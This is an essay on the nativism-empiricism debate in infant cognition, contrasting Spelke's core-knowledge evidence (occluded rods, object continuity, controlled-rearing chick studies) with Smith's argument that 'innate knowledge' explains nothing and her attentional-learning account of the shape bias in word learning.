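# Linda B. Smith's case against innate knowledge in infants, and what it implies for AI

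## Spelke's case that infants begin with knowledge of objects

Nativism is the view that some human knowledge is unlearned, and empiricism is the view that knowledge comes from experience. Philosophers debated the two views for some two thousand years with almost no evidence about infants. Developmental psychologists have since taken over the debate, and much of it now concerns physical objects. Adults assume that a broom handle continues behind a chair that partly hides it, and that a cup still exists inside a closed cupboard. Infants come to treat objects in much the same way, but psychologists disagree about whether they learn to do so.

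In 1999 the journal *Developmental Science* published a debate on the question, with an article by Renée Baillargeon, an article by Linda B. Smith and five short commentaries. Baillargeon, who studies how infants reason about physical events, thought the old dispute was a good source of hypotheses. She was willing to call at least one piece of object knowledge innate if infants turned out to be poorly equipped to learn it. Smith, who studies how young children learn words, argued that the idea of innate knowledge explains nothing, and used Elizabeth Spelke's research on infants' perception of objects as an example of the mistake. Spelke replied in one of the commentaries, *Innateness, learning and the development of object representation* (1999). This account of Smith's position is based on the commentaries, which quote her article with page numbers, and on her other papers.

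The two articles did not directly address each other's arguments. Marshall Haith, another of the commentators, complained that Smith had attacked nativism while Baillargeon had defended claims about what infants represent, and that neither had much chance to read the other beforehand. Haith, Elizabeth Bates and Pim Haselager all leaned towards Smith. Kurt Fischer and Jeffrey Stewart wanted to merge the two positions, while Spelke disagreed with both.

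The dispute is partly about the word "innate". Spelke uses it to mean not learned, and complains that Smith often uses it to mean preformed, or present in finished form from the start. In Spelke's sense, a structure is innate if it emerges before it has any function to serve and is not shaped by the organism's later encounters with the things it applies to. Such a structure can still develop through a long and complicated process of growth, and a good deal of learning can build on it. In *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, Spelke (1998) placed theories of object knowledge on a spectrum, from knowledge wholly shaped by encounters with objects to knowledge wholly independent of them, and judged the middle more plausible than either end.

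### The rod behind the block

Infants cannot report what they see, so researchers time how long they look. Infants look less and less at a display they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation, and usually look longer when something new appears. Researchers use the extra looking to measure how different the new display seems to the infant. Most of the evidence about young infants' knowledge of objects comes from this looking-time method.

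Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as one thing. In the first experiment, 32 infants with a mean age of just under four months sat about 95 centimetres from a small stage. Half of them watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a tan block that always hid its middle but not its top or bottom. The experimenters repeated the display until the infant's looking time over three consecutive trials had fallen to half its starting level. They then took the block away and showed two displays in turn, a complete rod and a rod with a ten-centimetre gap where the block had been. If the infants had seen a single rod behind the block, the broken one should be new to them. The other 16 infants, a baseline group, had first watched a display in which only the top of the rod moved and the bottom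 stayed still, which adults do not see as one object.

The table gives the results of this experiment and two later ones in the series. Each figure is how long infants looked at a test display when it was first shown, minus how long they looked on the last habituation trial.

| What the infants had watched | Complete object | Broken object |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving as a unit behind the block | 0.6 s | 32.2 s |
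| Top of the rod moving, bottom still | 8.2 s | 7.9 s |
| Rod at rest behind the block | 3.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Rod end and irregular polygon moving together behind the block | 5.4 s | 19.6 s |

The first row is the famous result, but the third and fourth are at least as interesting. When the rod stood still, infants showed no preference, although its two ends matched in colour and lined up. When the two visible parts differed in colour and shape and did not line up, but moved together, infants again treated the broken object as the new one. Adults responded differently. Of the displays in which ten students saw a single object, they gave the mismatched pair the weakest rating, below even the stationary rod. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993), in *Gestalt relations and object perception*, later found that colour, alignment and good shape had no effect on how three-month-olds divided up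 a scene, and only weak effects at five and nine months.

Kellman and Spelke concluded that infants may start out with an unlearned conception of objects as coherent things that move as units and persist as they move. The experiment counts against the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's view that children build up the perception of objects by acting on them, since four-month-olds can hardly act on objects, but it leaves open the possibility that they learn by looking. The effect came mostly from the first pair of test trials and had vanished by the second. Richard Bogartz and Jeanne Shinskey later ran a similar study and found equal looking at the two test displays. Spelke replied that this result was uninformative about hidden parts, because their control groups, who had seen the rods in full view, showed no preference for novelty either. Several other laboratories did obtain the original result.

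### The continuity principle

A rod with its middle covered is still mostly visible, but Spelke's stronger claims are about objects that are completely hidden. Her continuity principle is that objects continue to exist and move along unbroken paths, even when hidden. An object would violate this principle if it vanished in one place and appeared in another without moving through the space between, or if it passed through something solid.

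Baillargeon showed infants a block placed either beside a track or on it, and then a toy truck that ran down a ramp and behind a screen. A block on the track should have kept the truck from coming out the other side. When the truck came out anyway, infants of six and a half and eight months looked longer, as did girls of four months. An earlier study by William Ball concerns a related principle, that objects act on one another only by touching. Infants saw one object go behind a screen and a second, half-hidden object start to move at the far side, as if struck. With the screen gone, these infants looked longer at a version in which the first object stopped short of the second than did infants who had not seen the hidden event.

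The most important comparison for Spelke's case is between continuity and inertia. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke and colleagues (1994) proposed what they called the core knowledge thesis: common-sense knowledge of objects develops around constant principles that guide even the earliest reasoning. In the experiments, an object rolled behind a screen, which the experimenters then lifted to reveal the object at rest. Six-month-olds looked reliably longer when the object could have reached its resting place only by violating the continuity principle. They did not look longer when its resting place implied a sudden turn in mid-path, which would violate the principle of inertia. If anything, they looked longer at the outcome consistent with inertia.

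This matters because an infant who learned from experience would be expected to do better on inertia than on continuity. Babies constantly see things roll straight and fall down. Evidence for continuity is much harder to get, because objects drop out of view with every eye movement, and babies would have to infer that the objects were there throughout. In *Initial knowledge* (1994), Spelke generalised the point, arguing that infants' first knowledge captures what is most reliably true of objects but misses much that is obvious about them.

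In the same paper, Spelke reports a finding that is awkward for her case. When six-month-olds reach for a moving object, the pattern reverses. They aim further along its line of motion, as inertia requires, and a small screen across the path disrupts their reaching. Spelke concluded that separate systems guide reaching and watching. A reader less committed to knowledge as the explanation might conclude that infants have no single body of knowledge about objects.

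### The argument at full strength

Spelke gives several reasons to think that infants begin with knowledge of objects. One is that infants already respond to what they cannot see at three months, before they reach for things or crawl around them, so handling objects cannot have taught them to do this. Another is that the principles are abstract, applying to any object, and fit infants' experience less well than rival principles that infants lack.

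Spelke also makes a more philosophical argument. To learn that unsupported objects fall, a child has to register that the thing that lost its support is the same thing that fell, and that it is distinct from the table. So children need some way of picking out objects before they can learn about them. Spelke argues that infants pick objects out using the same principles they use to reason about them (cohesion, continuity and contact), and that they could not have learned those principles because they have no other way to divide the scene into objects to learn from. The argument is ingenious, but it depends heavily on the claim that infants use one set of principles for both tasks. Strictly, it shows only that something must divide up the scene before learning about objects begins. A sensitivity to common motion, like that revealed by the rod experiment, would be enough, and it is not obvious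 that such a sensitivity amounts to knowing that objects persist.

Spelke also holds that the early principles remain central in adults. We do not count a shadow, or the dust floating about a room, as one material object, because neither both holds together and displaces other things as objects do. She argues that the principles should survive into adulthood because later experience never contradicts a principle that is always true, and because whatever does not fit the principle is not perceived as an object in the first place. Finally, other animals share these abilities, which we would expect if the abilities evolved long ago, but not if human infants worked them out for themselves.

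Spelke's 2022 book *What Babies Know* keeps this structure and extends it. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, lists six systems of core knowledge, including those for objects, agents, number and places. The systems are automatic and unconscious, and they fall between perception and explicit concepts and beliefs. They emerge early in infancy, guide children's learning and keep working throughout life. Their intermediate position matters because critics had long objected to using the word "knowledge" for something so close to perception.

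### What longer looking shows

Haith, one of those critics, argued that looking-time experiments show only that infants discriminate one event from another, and that the basis of the discrimination is a matter of interpretation. If the experimenters removed the screen and let infants watch the whole event, infants would look longer at the odd outcome, and nobody would credit them with reasoning, because infants look at odd things. When the screen hides the object for a few seconds, a fading trace of it might be enough to produce the same result, since neurons in the primate brain often stay active for several seconds after an object disappears. The infant also need not have expected anything. She may notice, once the event is over, that it does not match others she remembers.

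Haith also doubted that discrimination of this kind counts as knowledge. When psychologists discovered that young infants can tell speech sounds apart, many took this as inborn knowledge of language, until others found that chinchillas make the same distinctions. This finding weakens Spelke's appeal to other animals, because an ability that humans share with chicks may be ancient and unlearned but still be a matter of perception rather than knowledge.

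Spelke had answered the fading-trace explanation a year earlier, in a published debate with Haith. In lighted surroundings, adults' sensory traces last less than a tenth as long as Haith's explanation requires, and nobody had found longer ones in infants. Other studies used longer delays, or objects that moved while hidden. And in the rod experiment the infants had never seen the middle of the rod, so they had no trace of it. This last reply seems decisive against the fading trace as a general explanation. It does much less to justify words like "expect" and "reason", and Haith's complaint about them stands.

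Nora Newcombe made a similar complaint in a 2014 address, which the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Exploring Infant Cognition*. Infants watching an impossible event "just think it looks a little weird", Newcombe said, and that is enough to make them look longer. She described an experiment in which a p-shaped object, blue on one side and yellow on the other, fell behind a screen without turning and came out with the wrong side showing. Six-month-olds looked longer only if they had handled the object first. Among ten-month-olds, the effect came from those who could already walk. The study tested rotation, not continuity, but it shows that experience can change how long infants look, the measure from which nativists infer unlearned knowledge.

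### Nine hundred hours

Bates raised a different objection, that the infants had already had time to learn. Most of Baillargeon's infants were at least three months old. A three-month-old has lived 90 days and been awake for about 900 hours, or 54,000 minutes. Artificial neural networks with 40 units can learn a great deal in 54,000 trials, and an infant's brain is much larger. Baillargeon had argued that infants learn only from contrasting cases, which never occur for continuity. Bates answered that any creature that predicts what comes next gets a contrasting case every time a prediction fails. She accepted that genes constrain the layout of the brain and the timing of its growth, but she rejected innate representations.

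The arithmetic is only rough, since a minute of waking life is not a training trial, but nativists still have to answer it. Their best reply is a point Spelke made against Baillargeon in the same issue, that showing infants could learn something does not show that they do. Infants might be able to learn to close their hands on an object placed in the palm, for example, but they do this even if they have never encountered a graspable object. For Spelke, evidence of learning must show that different surroundings produce different knowledge. By that standard, neither side can settle the matter by studying three-month-olds, because all of them have grown up among solid, persisting objects. *Origins of Knowledge* (2015), a review of research on newly hatched and newborn animals, also concedes that the infant data fit early learning as well as they fit unlearned ability.

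Researchers tried to get round this difficulty by testing younger infants, and the results at first favoured the empiricists. Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns a version of the rod test, and the newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as though they had seen two separate pieces. Two-month-olds showed no preference. This reversal between birth and four months looks very like learning, but Spelke pointed out that it might equally reflect a change in eyesight. When Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin altered the display in three ways that made the common motion easier to detect, two-month-olds responded as four-month-olds do. Clearer depth cues did not help newborns. Spelke acknowledged in 1998 that newborns see motion so poorly that their failure could mean either that they have no system for representing objects or that they have one but it receives too little visual information.

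### Chicks raised without ordinary objects

Domestic chicks allow a cleaner test. They see and walk well soon after hatching, and they imprint, meaning they attach to the first conspicuous object they meet and try to stay near it. Experimenters can control everything a chick has ever seen, and they can tell what it wants from where it walks, without having to interpret its looking.

Regolin and Vallortigara (1995), in *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, kept chicks for two days in a cage that was empty except for a hanging triangle, which nothing ever covered. The chicks then treated a triangle with its centre covered as their familiar object, and preferred it to displays of the same visible fragments with nothing in front of them. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, hid the object the chicks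 had imprinted on and let them choose between two screens that differed in slant, height or width. The chicks chose the screen that could have concealed the object, whether or not they had been able to touch or peck it beforehand.

Wood, Ullman and colleagues, including Spelke, ran the most demanding experiments, reported in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024). They hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers whose walls displayed a virtual world. In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a single moving object that was never hidden. Each chick then took more than 700 tests. The object went behind one of two screens and stayed there for two minutes, and all eight chicks spent more of the first minute by the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen slid across to cover the object and carried it back to one side,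 so the chick had to track the object while it was hidden. Seven of the eight succeeded.

The second experiment gave chicks evidence against object permanence. Four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other, which they saw thousands of times. Four more grew up in a normal world. When tested, both groups went to the screen where the object had disappeared. The chicks from the odd world had not learned its rule, even though it was perfectly regular.

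The groups were small, with four chicks each, but each chick supplied a lot of data and all eight showed the effect. A more serious worry is that a chick could pass the second test with no notion of a continuous path, by going to where it last saw the object. The sliding-screen trials make that explanation unlikely for the first experiment, but the second had no such trials. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the species, also reports that chicks have trouble predicting where a ball will stop from the direction it was moving before it went out of sight.

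Bates's objection hardly applies to these birds, which had either no experience of hidden objects or only misleading experience. Wood and colleagues suggest that the ability develops before hatching. Long before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina as bounded patches that move along connected paths. A learning rule that strengthens links between neurons firing in close succession could turn these waves into a readiness to see persisting objects. If so, the ability is innate in Spelke's sense, since the chick has not yet encountered any objects, but it also has a developmental history that researchers can study.

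It is uncertain how far all this applies to human infants, and even in chicks experience plays a part. Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019), in *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, raised some chicks with an object that jumped from place to place in plain view. Those chicks failed to develop object permanence. Spelke's second test of innateness is that later encounters with objects do not shape the structure. Object permanence in chicks passes this test when the violations happen behind a screen, but fails it when the chicks can see them. Wood and colleagues accept this, and leave open which experiences the ability needs.

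## Smith's argument that "innate knowledge" explains nothing, and Spelke's reply

Wood and colleagues' chicks had never seen anything hidden before the test, yet they went to the correct screen. Nativists take results like this as evidence that knowledge of objects is innate. No such result could answer Smith's objection, which was that calling knowledge innate does not explain how it got there, even when it appears early and without teaching.

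### Fingers and toes

Smith argued that knowledge develops the way fingers and toes do. A fertilised egg contains no fingers. They form over weeks as genes, cells and their chemical surroundings act on one another, and biologists explain them by tracing that sequence. In Smith's view, minds develop through similar interactions. According to Fischer and Stewart, the theory behind this view, which Smith developed with Esther Thelen, covers interactions among levels ranging from molecules to culture, and processes lasting from milliseconds to years.

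The comparison recalls an old dispute in embryology. Some early biologists believed in preformation, the view that the embryo starts as a tiny, complete human being and only grows. Their opponents believed in epigenesis, the view that interactions build the body step by step from simpler material. Epigenesis won. Preformation was a poor explanation in any case, because it didn't explain how the tiny human being came to have fingers. Smith thinks innate knowledge has the same fault, because a psychologist who explains a four-month-old's understanding of objects by an innate understanding of objects still has to explain where the innate understanding came from. Fischer and Stewart borrowed the phrase "trading the problematic chicken for the unexplained egg" to make a similar complaint about Baillargeon.

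Elman, Bates and colleagues had argued in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) that calling a behaviour innate does not explain how it develops. Some people who use the word mean that particular genes exist to produce that behaviour and no other, and they mistake this claim for an explanation. Others mean only that genes are involved, which is true of everything an animal does.

### Cranes and skyhooks

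Smith divided explanations of development into cranes and skyhooks, terms the philosopher Daniel Dennett had used in writing about evolution. A crane stands on the ground and lifts things by ordinary machinery, while a skyhook hangs from nothing. Smith called an explanation a crane if it relies on processes that scientists already know exist and can produce the outcome. She counted her own account of the shape bias, young children's tendency to extend a new object name to things of the same shape, as a crane because it relies on ordinary associative learning. She counted Spelke's continuity principle as a skyhook, one of several "hypothetical contrivances" with no basis in what scientists know about how minds or brains work. She wrote that only cranes were honest science, and that the concept of innate knowledge was "just not alignable with" the goal of a mechanistic understanding of development.

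Spelke replied first that Smith was attacking a view nobody held. Nativists use "innate" to mean "not learned", not "preformed". Toes, for example, develop without being learned. A child does not grow them by watching other people's or by encountering situations that require them. Toes form before they are used, and the child's later encounters with the world do not determine their structure. They are therefore innate by Spelke's tests, and she wrote that "the most radical nativist would not disagree" with Smith's claim that knowledge develops as toes do. Spelke found the same confusion in *Rethinking Innateness*, which carefully separates the two meanings at the start but later treats evidence against preformation as evidence for learning.

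This reply uses Smith's favourite example against her, but it has a weakness. Calling knowledge "not learned" rules out one way it could have arisen without explaining how it did arise. We understand toes because embryologists found out how they form, and knowing only that children do not learn them would not have been enough.

A year earlier, Spelke had addressed the charge that nativism is empty and leaves the explaining to biologists. She argued that every theory of cognitive development has to describe what the child starts with and how that turns into adult knowledge. Even extreme empiricists take the senses and some learning mechanism as given. A theory should be judged by how well the whole of it accounts for development. One that gives the infant very little to start with may look simpler, but it will usually need a more complicated account of how the child comes to know what adults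 know.

So an unlearned starting point is not unscientific in itself. Saying that babies already represent objects as persisting may explain how they learn about objects so quickly. But calling that representation innate does not explain why they have it. This part of Smith's argument still holds, and it is a reasonable objection to any nativist who offers no further explanation.

The philosopher J. Brendan Ritchie thinks the complaint is misdirected if it is aimed at the definition of "innate" as "not learned". In *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, he argues that the definition only has to separate the abilities a learner brings to learning from the ones that result from it, which a negative definition can do. Nativists may still need to explain how the unlearned abilities develop, but Ritchie regards that as a problem for their theories rather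 than for the definition.

### False or heretical

Spelke also objected to the lesson Smith drew from embryology. Biologists gave up preformation because they studied eggs and embryos and found evidence against it. They had to be open to the possibility that it was true. If they had decided in advance that a preformed organism was incompatible with the goals of their science, they would have had no reason to run experiments. Spelke concluded that the history shows preformation to be false but does not support treating it as heresy.

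Spelke is right about this. Whether a chick can keep track of a hidden object before it has seen one hidden is a question of fact, and Wood and colleagues found a way to answer it. Smith has a good case that a positive answer would leave the ability unexplained, but that is no reason not to ask. A psychologist who wants to trace the causes of the ability needs the answer to know whether to look for them in the chick's development before hatching or in its experience afterward.

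### Contiguity

Spelke's most pointed reply was that Smith relied on an innate principle herself. An animal that learns by association links events that happen close together in time. It cannot have learned this principle, called contiguity, by association, because it needs the principle to associate anything. Spelke complained that Smith cited no evidence for contiguity or against continuity, and simply declared the first good and the second bad. Contiguity also has sceptics, including the psychologist C. R. Gallistel.

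Haselager thought that Smith's choice was easy to defend, because association is a basic process that scientists understand both psychologically and in terms of neurons. Baillargeon describes infants' learning at a formal level, as a kind of reasoning from evidence. Under that description some of the premises are missing, and innate beliefs are the obvious way to fill the gaps. Haselager therefore saw Baillargeon's nativism as a consequence of her level of description. He conceded, though, that working at a basic level does not settle the dispute by itself, since an explanation made of well-understood parts can still be wrong.

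Spelke's reply succeeds against the claim that only nativists have skyhooks, because if relying on something unlearned made an explanation dishonest, Smith's would be dishonest too. But the two principles differ somewhat. Contiguity is a rule for how connections change, and neuroscientists can point to neurons that follow something like it. Continuity, as Spelke stated it in the 1990s, describes what infants take for granted about objects and leaves open what in the brain makes them do so. Work by Wood and colleagues may fill that gap. They think a learning rule prepares chicks before hatching by linking neurons that fire in close succession, which is a form of contiguity. If they are right, the continuity principle rests on the kind of mechanism Smith recommended.

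Spelke also pointed to a gap in Smith's account of word learning. A child who learns to attend to the shapes of named objects must already see objects, and Smith's account takes this for granted. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had asked why people see objects and not the holes between them, since the holes have shapes too.

### Haith's gene and a model of hidden objects

Haith favoured Smith's view of development but was more relaxed about the word "innate". Mendel and his successors made a lot of progress with the idea of a gene before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and later discoveries did not undo that progress. Haith thought that psychologists might likewise learn a great deal by treating some early ability as a unit, without knowing how it arose. Smith could study the ability's origins while Spelke and Baillargeon studied what it makes possible.

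The analogy is fair, but Mendel's gene was useful because it predicted the proportions in which traits appear among offspring. A claim of innateness should also make predictions. Spelke's claim predicts that chicks will follow hidden objects at the first opportunity, even after a misleading upbringing, and the rearing experiments partly supported this.

Haith was willing to talk about innate structures that make knowledge likely, but not about innate knowledge. Spelke had named depth perception as one of the two best-supported cases, but Haith pointed out that infants perceive depth long before they show any fear of going over an edge, and he doubted that they know what depth means for them.

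Fischer and Stewart applied Smith's own standard to her, saying that if mechanisms are what count, a "vague metaphor about fingers and toes" will not help. They preferred a 1995 computer model by Mareschal, Plunkett and Harris, in which one neural network predicts where a moving object will go and another identifies what it is. The model learns to predict positions before it learns to search for hidden objects, because searching requires both kinds of information at once. This might explain why infants look longer at an impossible event months before they will reach for a hidden toy. Their criticism of the metaphor is justified, though Smith's experiments on word learning are much more specific.

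### What exactly might be innate

Bates agreed with Smith that psychologists would be better off without the word "innate", but she and her colleagues accepted much of what nativists use it for. *Rethinking Innateness* distinguishes three ways biology might constrain what a brain comes to know. It might fix representations, meaning the detailed pattern of connections between neurons in the cortex. It might fix architecture, such as the types and density of neurons and the routes between regions. Or it might fix the timing of developmental events.

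Artificial neural networks make the distinction easier to see. A designer chooses a network's architecture, which includes how many units it has, how they connect and what learning rule they follow. If the connection strengths start out random, the network initially knows nothing about its task, even if its architecture suits the task well. To give it innate representations, the designer would have to set those strengths in advance.

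Bates thought that the evidence from neuroscience supported innate architecture and timing. For instance, the primary visual cortex of primates has twice as many neurons as any other area, and the difference is already there as the neurons are being produced. But the detailed connections depend on input from the body and the world. She and her colleagues held that knowledge consists in those connections, so they concluded that probably no higher-level knowledge is innate. They called the opposing view representational nativism and quoted Spelke's *Initial knowledge* as an example.

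This is more useful than Smith's blanket rejection, because it allows for much inborn structure and says where to look for it. But it assumes that knowledge consists of cortical connections, which Spelke's definition of innateness does not require. In the same group's reply to critics, *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is 'Innate'?*, Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues (1998) also admitted that the line between representations and architecture can blur. Suppose a network starts with random connections, but its layout and learning rule drive it to the same final state whatever activity passes through it. Experience would then only trigger a result that was already settled. The group said nobody had shown that any cortical system for cognition works like this. The chicks raised with misleading screens come fairly close, but birds have no mammalian-type cortex, and some kinds of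 misleading experience do affect chicks.

### Calls to abandon the debate

In 2007 Spelke and Katherine Kinzler proposed that the human mind has a small number of separate core systems. They presented this as a middle way between a single general-purpose learner and a collection of countless special-purpose devices. Spencer, Blumberg and colleagues (2009), in *Short Arms and Talking Eggs*, answered that developmental scientists should stop tolerating the nativist-empiricist debate. Using examples from imprinting, spatial cognition and language, they argued that development consists of cascades of interactions between genes, environments and everything in between, and that the experiences it depends on are often not obvious.

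Moore (2009), in *Probing Predispositions*, took their side, while noting that Spelke and Kinzler had not explicitly called any behaviour innate. Moore's best argument comes from a 1953 paper by Daniel Lehrman. If an animal develops an ability without a certain experience, we learn that the experience was unnecessary, but not what was necessary. The chick experiments are open to this objection because they rule out practice with hidden objects as the cause but don't identify the actual cause. Moore also pointed out a strange case in which Spelke and Kinzler had attributed three-month-olds' preference for faces of their own race to a core system, although babies develop this preference only if they have had particular experiences.

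A nativist can accept Lehrman's point without giving anything up. Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity and Bootstrapping*, says that her argument for innate representations is about theories of learning, not theories of development in general. Spelke made much the same point in 1998. Everyone agrees that genes do nothing without an environment. The dispute is about whether we come to know about things by encountering them.

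The two sides can cite nearly the same biology for opposite conclusions, and in the following case their disagreement is almost entirely about the word "innate". In many mammals, cells in the visual system sort themselves into groups that serve the left eye or the right. In the cortex, these groups are known as ocular dominance columns. Spencer, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Seeing the world through a third eye*, treat the columns as a perfect example of epigenesis and as inconsistent with nativism. Ritchie discusses similar sorting at a relay station between the eye and the cortex. Chemical signals lay down rough layers there, and spontaneous bursts of activity in the retina then refine them. The refinement follows the kind of rule that governs some learning. But Ritchie holds that learning requires input caused by the environment, and this input comes from inside the animal, so the result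 is unlearned and plausibly innate.

Smith also came to reject the question of whether knowledge is innate or learned. *Beyond Origins*, which she wrote with Lisa Byrge and Olaf Sporns, calls it ill-posed. In *Developmental process emerges from extended brain–body–behavior networks*, the same three researchers describe development as a process in which the brain's anatomy and activity shape each other, and changes in infants' bodies and behaviour change the input their brains receive. A baby who has started to crawl, for example, sees different things from one who has not. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could divide an adult's knowledge into innate and learned parts, but a weaker reason to reject narrower questions, such as whether a newly hatched chick can do something the first time it has the chance.

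### Spelke's revised definition

The argument resumed when Spelke published *What Babies Know*. Moore, now writing with David Lewkowicz, complained that she had not said clearly what learning is, and defined it as "functional changes that result from experiences". Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, objected that this was far too broad, since a concussion from a fall can change how someone thinks but is not learning. Moore and Lewkowicz also wanted researchers to treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until experiments ruled it out. Spelke called this an impossible standard, because even an animal's heartbeat provides stimulation and no experimenter can remove it.

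Both replies are fair, but neither explains where core systems come from. Spelke suspects that experience does shape the brain before birth, and that the most important experiences are those the core systems generate internally. Smith could reasonably ask how those systems formed.

Spelke did change her definition of innateness, in response to a different commentator, Schulz. She now calls a cognitive system innate if it is present and working at the infant's first effective informational encounters with the things it applies to. The book had said "perceptual" encounters, so a child who had heard about whales in bedtime stories would have counted as having innate knowledge of whales on first seeing one. Spelke revised her definition of learning to match, so that a system is learned if the learner's informational encounters with the relevant kind of thing shape it.

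In 1999 Spelke also required that later encounters not shape an innate structure. The new definition drops this condition, so a system can be both innate and learned. Object permanence in chicks may be an example, since it works the first time an object disappears but fails to develop in chicks that have watched objects jump from place to place. The new definition is much closer to Smith's position than Spelke's 1999 commentary, where "innate" meant "not learned".

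## Smith's alternative: knowledge built by ordinary processes

Smith could offer the kind of evidence of learning that Spelke asks for, though not about infants' knowledge of objects. Her main example in 1999 was the shape bias in young children's naming. Smith argued that children acquire this bias by learning words, even though it looks like something they would need before learning words.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the problem that the bias helps to solve. A traveller who doesn't know the local language sees a speaker point into the distance and say "Gavagai!" The word could refer to an animal, its tail, its colour or the animal together with the grass. A child learning a first language faces the same uncertainty with every new noun. Through the 1980s and 1990s, developmental psychologists generally favoured the explanation that built-in constraints lead all children to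 form the same kinds of categories.

### The naming task

Barbara Landau, Smith and Susan Jones introduced the standard test of the shape bias in 1988. An experimenter holds up an unfamiliar object, says "This is a dax," and asks which of several other objects is also a dax. One matches the first object in shape but not material, and another matches it in material but not shape. By about age two, children usually choose the one with the same shape. When the experimenter doesn't name the object and just asks which things are alike, their choices are less systematic, so the preference for shape depends on the task.

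Smith's explanation, the attentional learning account, has four steps. A child first learns names for particular things, such as this ball and that cup. After meeting several balls and several cups, the child learns that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. Once the child knows enough such categories, the child generalizes that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. From then on, hearing a new name draws the child's attention to shape, so the child can extend the name correctly after seeing one example and learns further nouns faster.

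Grammar also comes to direct children's attention. In English, "a" usually goes with nouns for objects that share a shape, as cups do with other cups, and "some" often goes with nouns for substances, such as sand and milk. English-speaking children who hear "a dax" tend to choose by shape, while hearing "some dax" shifts them towards material if the thing is not solid. A child doesn't need to reason about nouns to do this, because the phrase and the shape have gone together many times.

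Samuelson and Smith (2000), in *Grounding Development in Cognitive Processes*, describe a study that followed children from 15 to 20 months of age. About two thirds of the nouns these children were learning were count nouns, the kind that can follow "a", and over 90 per cent of those named categories whose members adults judge to be alike in shape. At first the children learned nouns slowly and applied new names to other objects unsystematically. Once they had learned about 35 shape-based nouns, their noun learning sped up and they began to apply new names by shape in the laboratory. Smith's account predicts this sequence, but an improvement in memory or vision could have caused both changes.

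### Seven weeks of wifs and zups

*Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002) reports a stronger test, which gave children the relevant experience early to see whether the bias followed. The 16 children were 17 months old, too young to extend names systematically by shape. Eight came in once a week for seven weeks and learned the invented names wif, zup, dax and lug. Each name applied to two objects of the same shape but different size, colour and texture. The experimenter, a parent and the child played with each pair for five minutes, and the experimenter named each object at least ten times. Halfway through each five minutes, the experimenter brought out an object of a different shape, said, for example, that it was not a wif, and put it away. The other eight children had no training.

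In the eighth week the children heard one of the trained names and chose among three new objects, one matching the original in shape, one in colour and one in texture. In the ninth week the names were new as well. A child who chose at random would pick the object with the matching shape a third of the time.

The second experiment, with 24 children of the same age and six weekly sessions, tested which part of the training mattered. One group had the original training. Another played with the same pairs but never heard them named. A third heard the names, but the experimenters had regrouped the objects so that those in each category shared a colour in two categories and a texture in two others.

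| Group | Trained categories: chose by the property that defined the category | New names and objects: chose by shape |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, trained | 88% | 70% |
| First experiment, untrained | 36% (shape) | 34% |
| Second experiment, original training | 66% | 65% |
| Second experiment, no names | 62% | 32% |
| Second experiment, colour and texture categories | 67% | 34% |

The group that heard no names is the most informative. These children learned that the training objects went together by shape, but they did not apply this to new names and new objects. Practice with shapes produced the bias only when the children also heard the names.

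The training also affected the words children learned at home. Over eight weeks in the first experiment, the trained children gained an average of 41 object names (a 256 per cent increase), while the untrained children gained 14 (a 78 per cent increase). The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned. These figures come from checklists that parents filled in, and parents who had watched the naming games might have played them at home. The second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Parents of the colour-and-texture group heard just as much naming, yet by the fifth session their children knew fewer object names than the children given the original training.

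The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only eight children. In *Autistic Children Learn the Shape Bias for Object Labels*, Belluck, Nguyen and colleagues later found a similar effect on autistic children's choices but no evidence of a gain in vocabulary, though their sample was also small. The original study's training categories were also neater than those of real nouns, which are seldom organised by shape alone. And the study shows only that children can learn the bias in this way. To show that they ordinarily do, Smith needs evidence that children with different everyday experience develop different biases.

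### How reproducible the bias is

Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues reviewed thirty years of such evidence in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. Smith was a co-author, so the review is not independent of her. The team concedes that the first experiment's sample and statistical power were inadequate by today's standards, but concludes that the effect is robust. The number of words a child says predicts the shape bias better than age does. Children who are late to talk show at best a weak shape bias as a group, and some prefer texture.

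Children who know more names for solid things that are alike in material, such as chalk and ice, are also less likely to extend new names by shape. The language a child learns matters too. Japanese, unlike English, has different verbs for the presence of animate and inanimate things. Researchers showed children objects with four short pipe cleaners that might pass for limbs, and named the objects in sentences that marked them as animate. Japanese-speaking children extended the name only to things alike in both shape and texture, as if the objects were animals, while English-speaking children extended it by shape. By Spelke's own standard, this difference is good evidence of learning.

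Small changes to the task can also alter the result. In one study, children who warmed up with balls of modelling dough paid more attention to material afterwards than children who warmed up with a rubber duck. Sixteen-month-olds seated in a highchair, where they usually eat foods such as applesauce, handled the test materials more messily and chose by material more often than those at a table.

Kucker and colleagues think psychologists should try to explain variations like these, which they consider more informative than exact repetitions of old experiments. One danger is that a theory that can explain every failed replication is hard to refute. But the attentional learning account makes predictions that could prove false, and the training study tested one. An independent synthesis of the literature, *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, also found strong overall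 evidence for the bias, but warned that most of the studies involved English-speaking children.

### Do concepts guide naming?

Many psychologists accept that the shape bias exists but think Smith has the wrong explanation. In their view, children attend to shape because it is a good clue to what kind of thing an object is, and they can disregard shape when they have better information.

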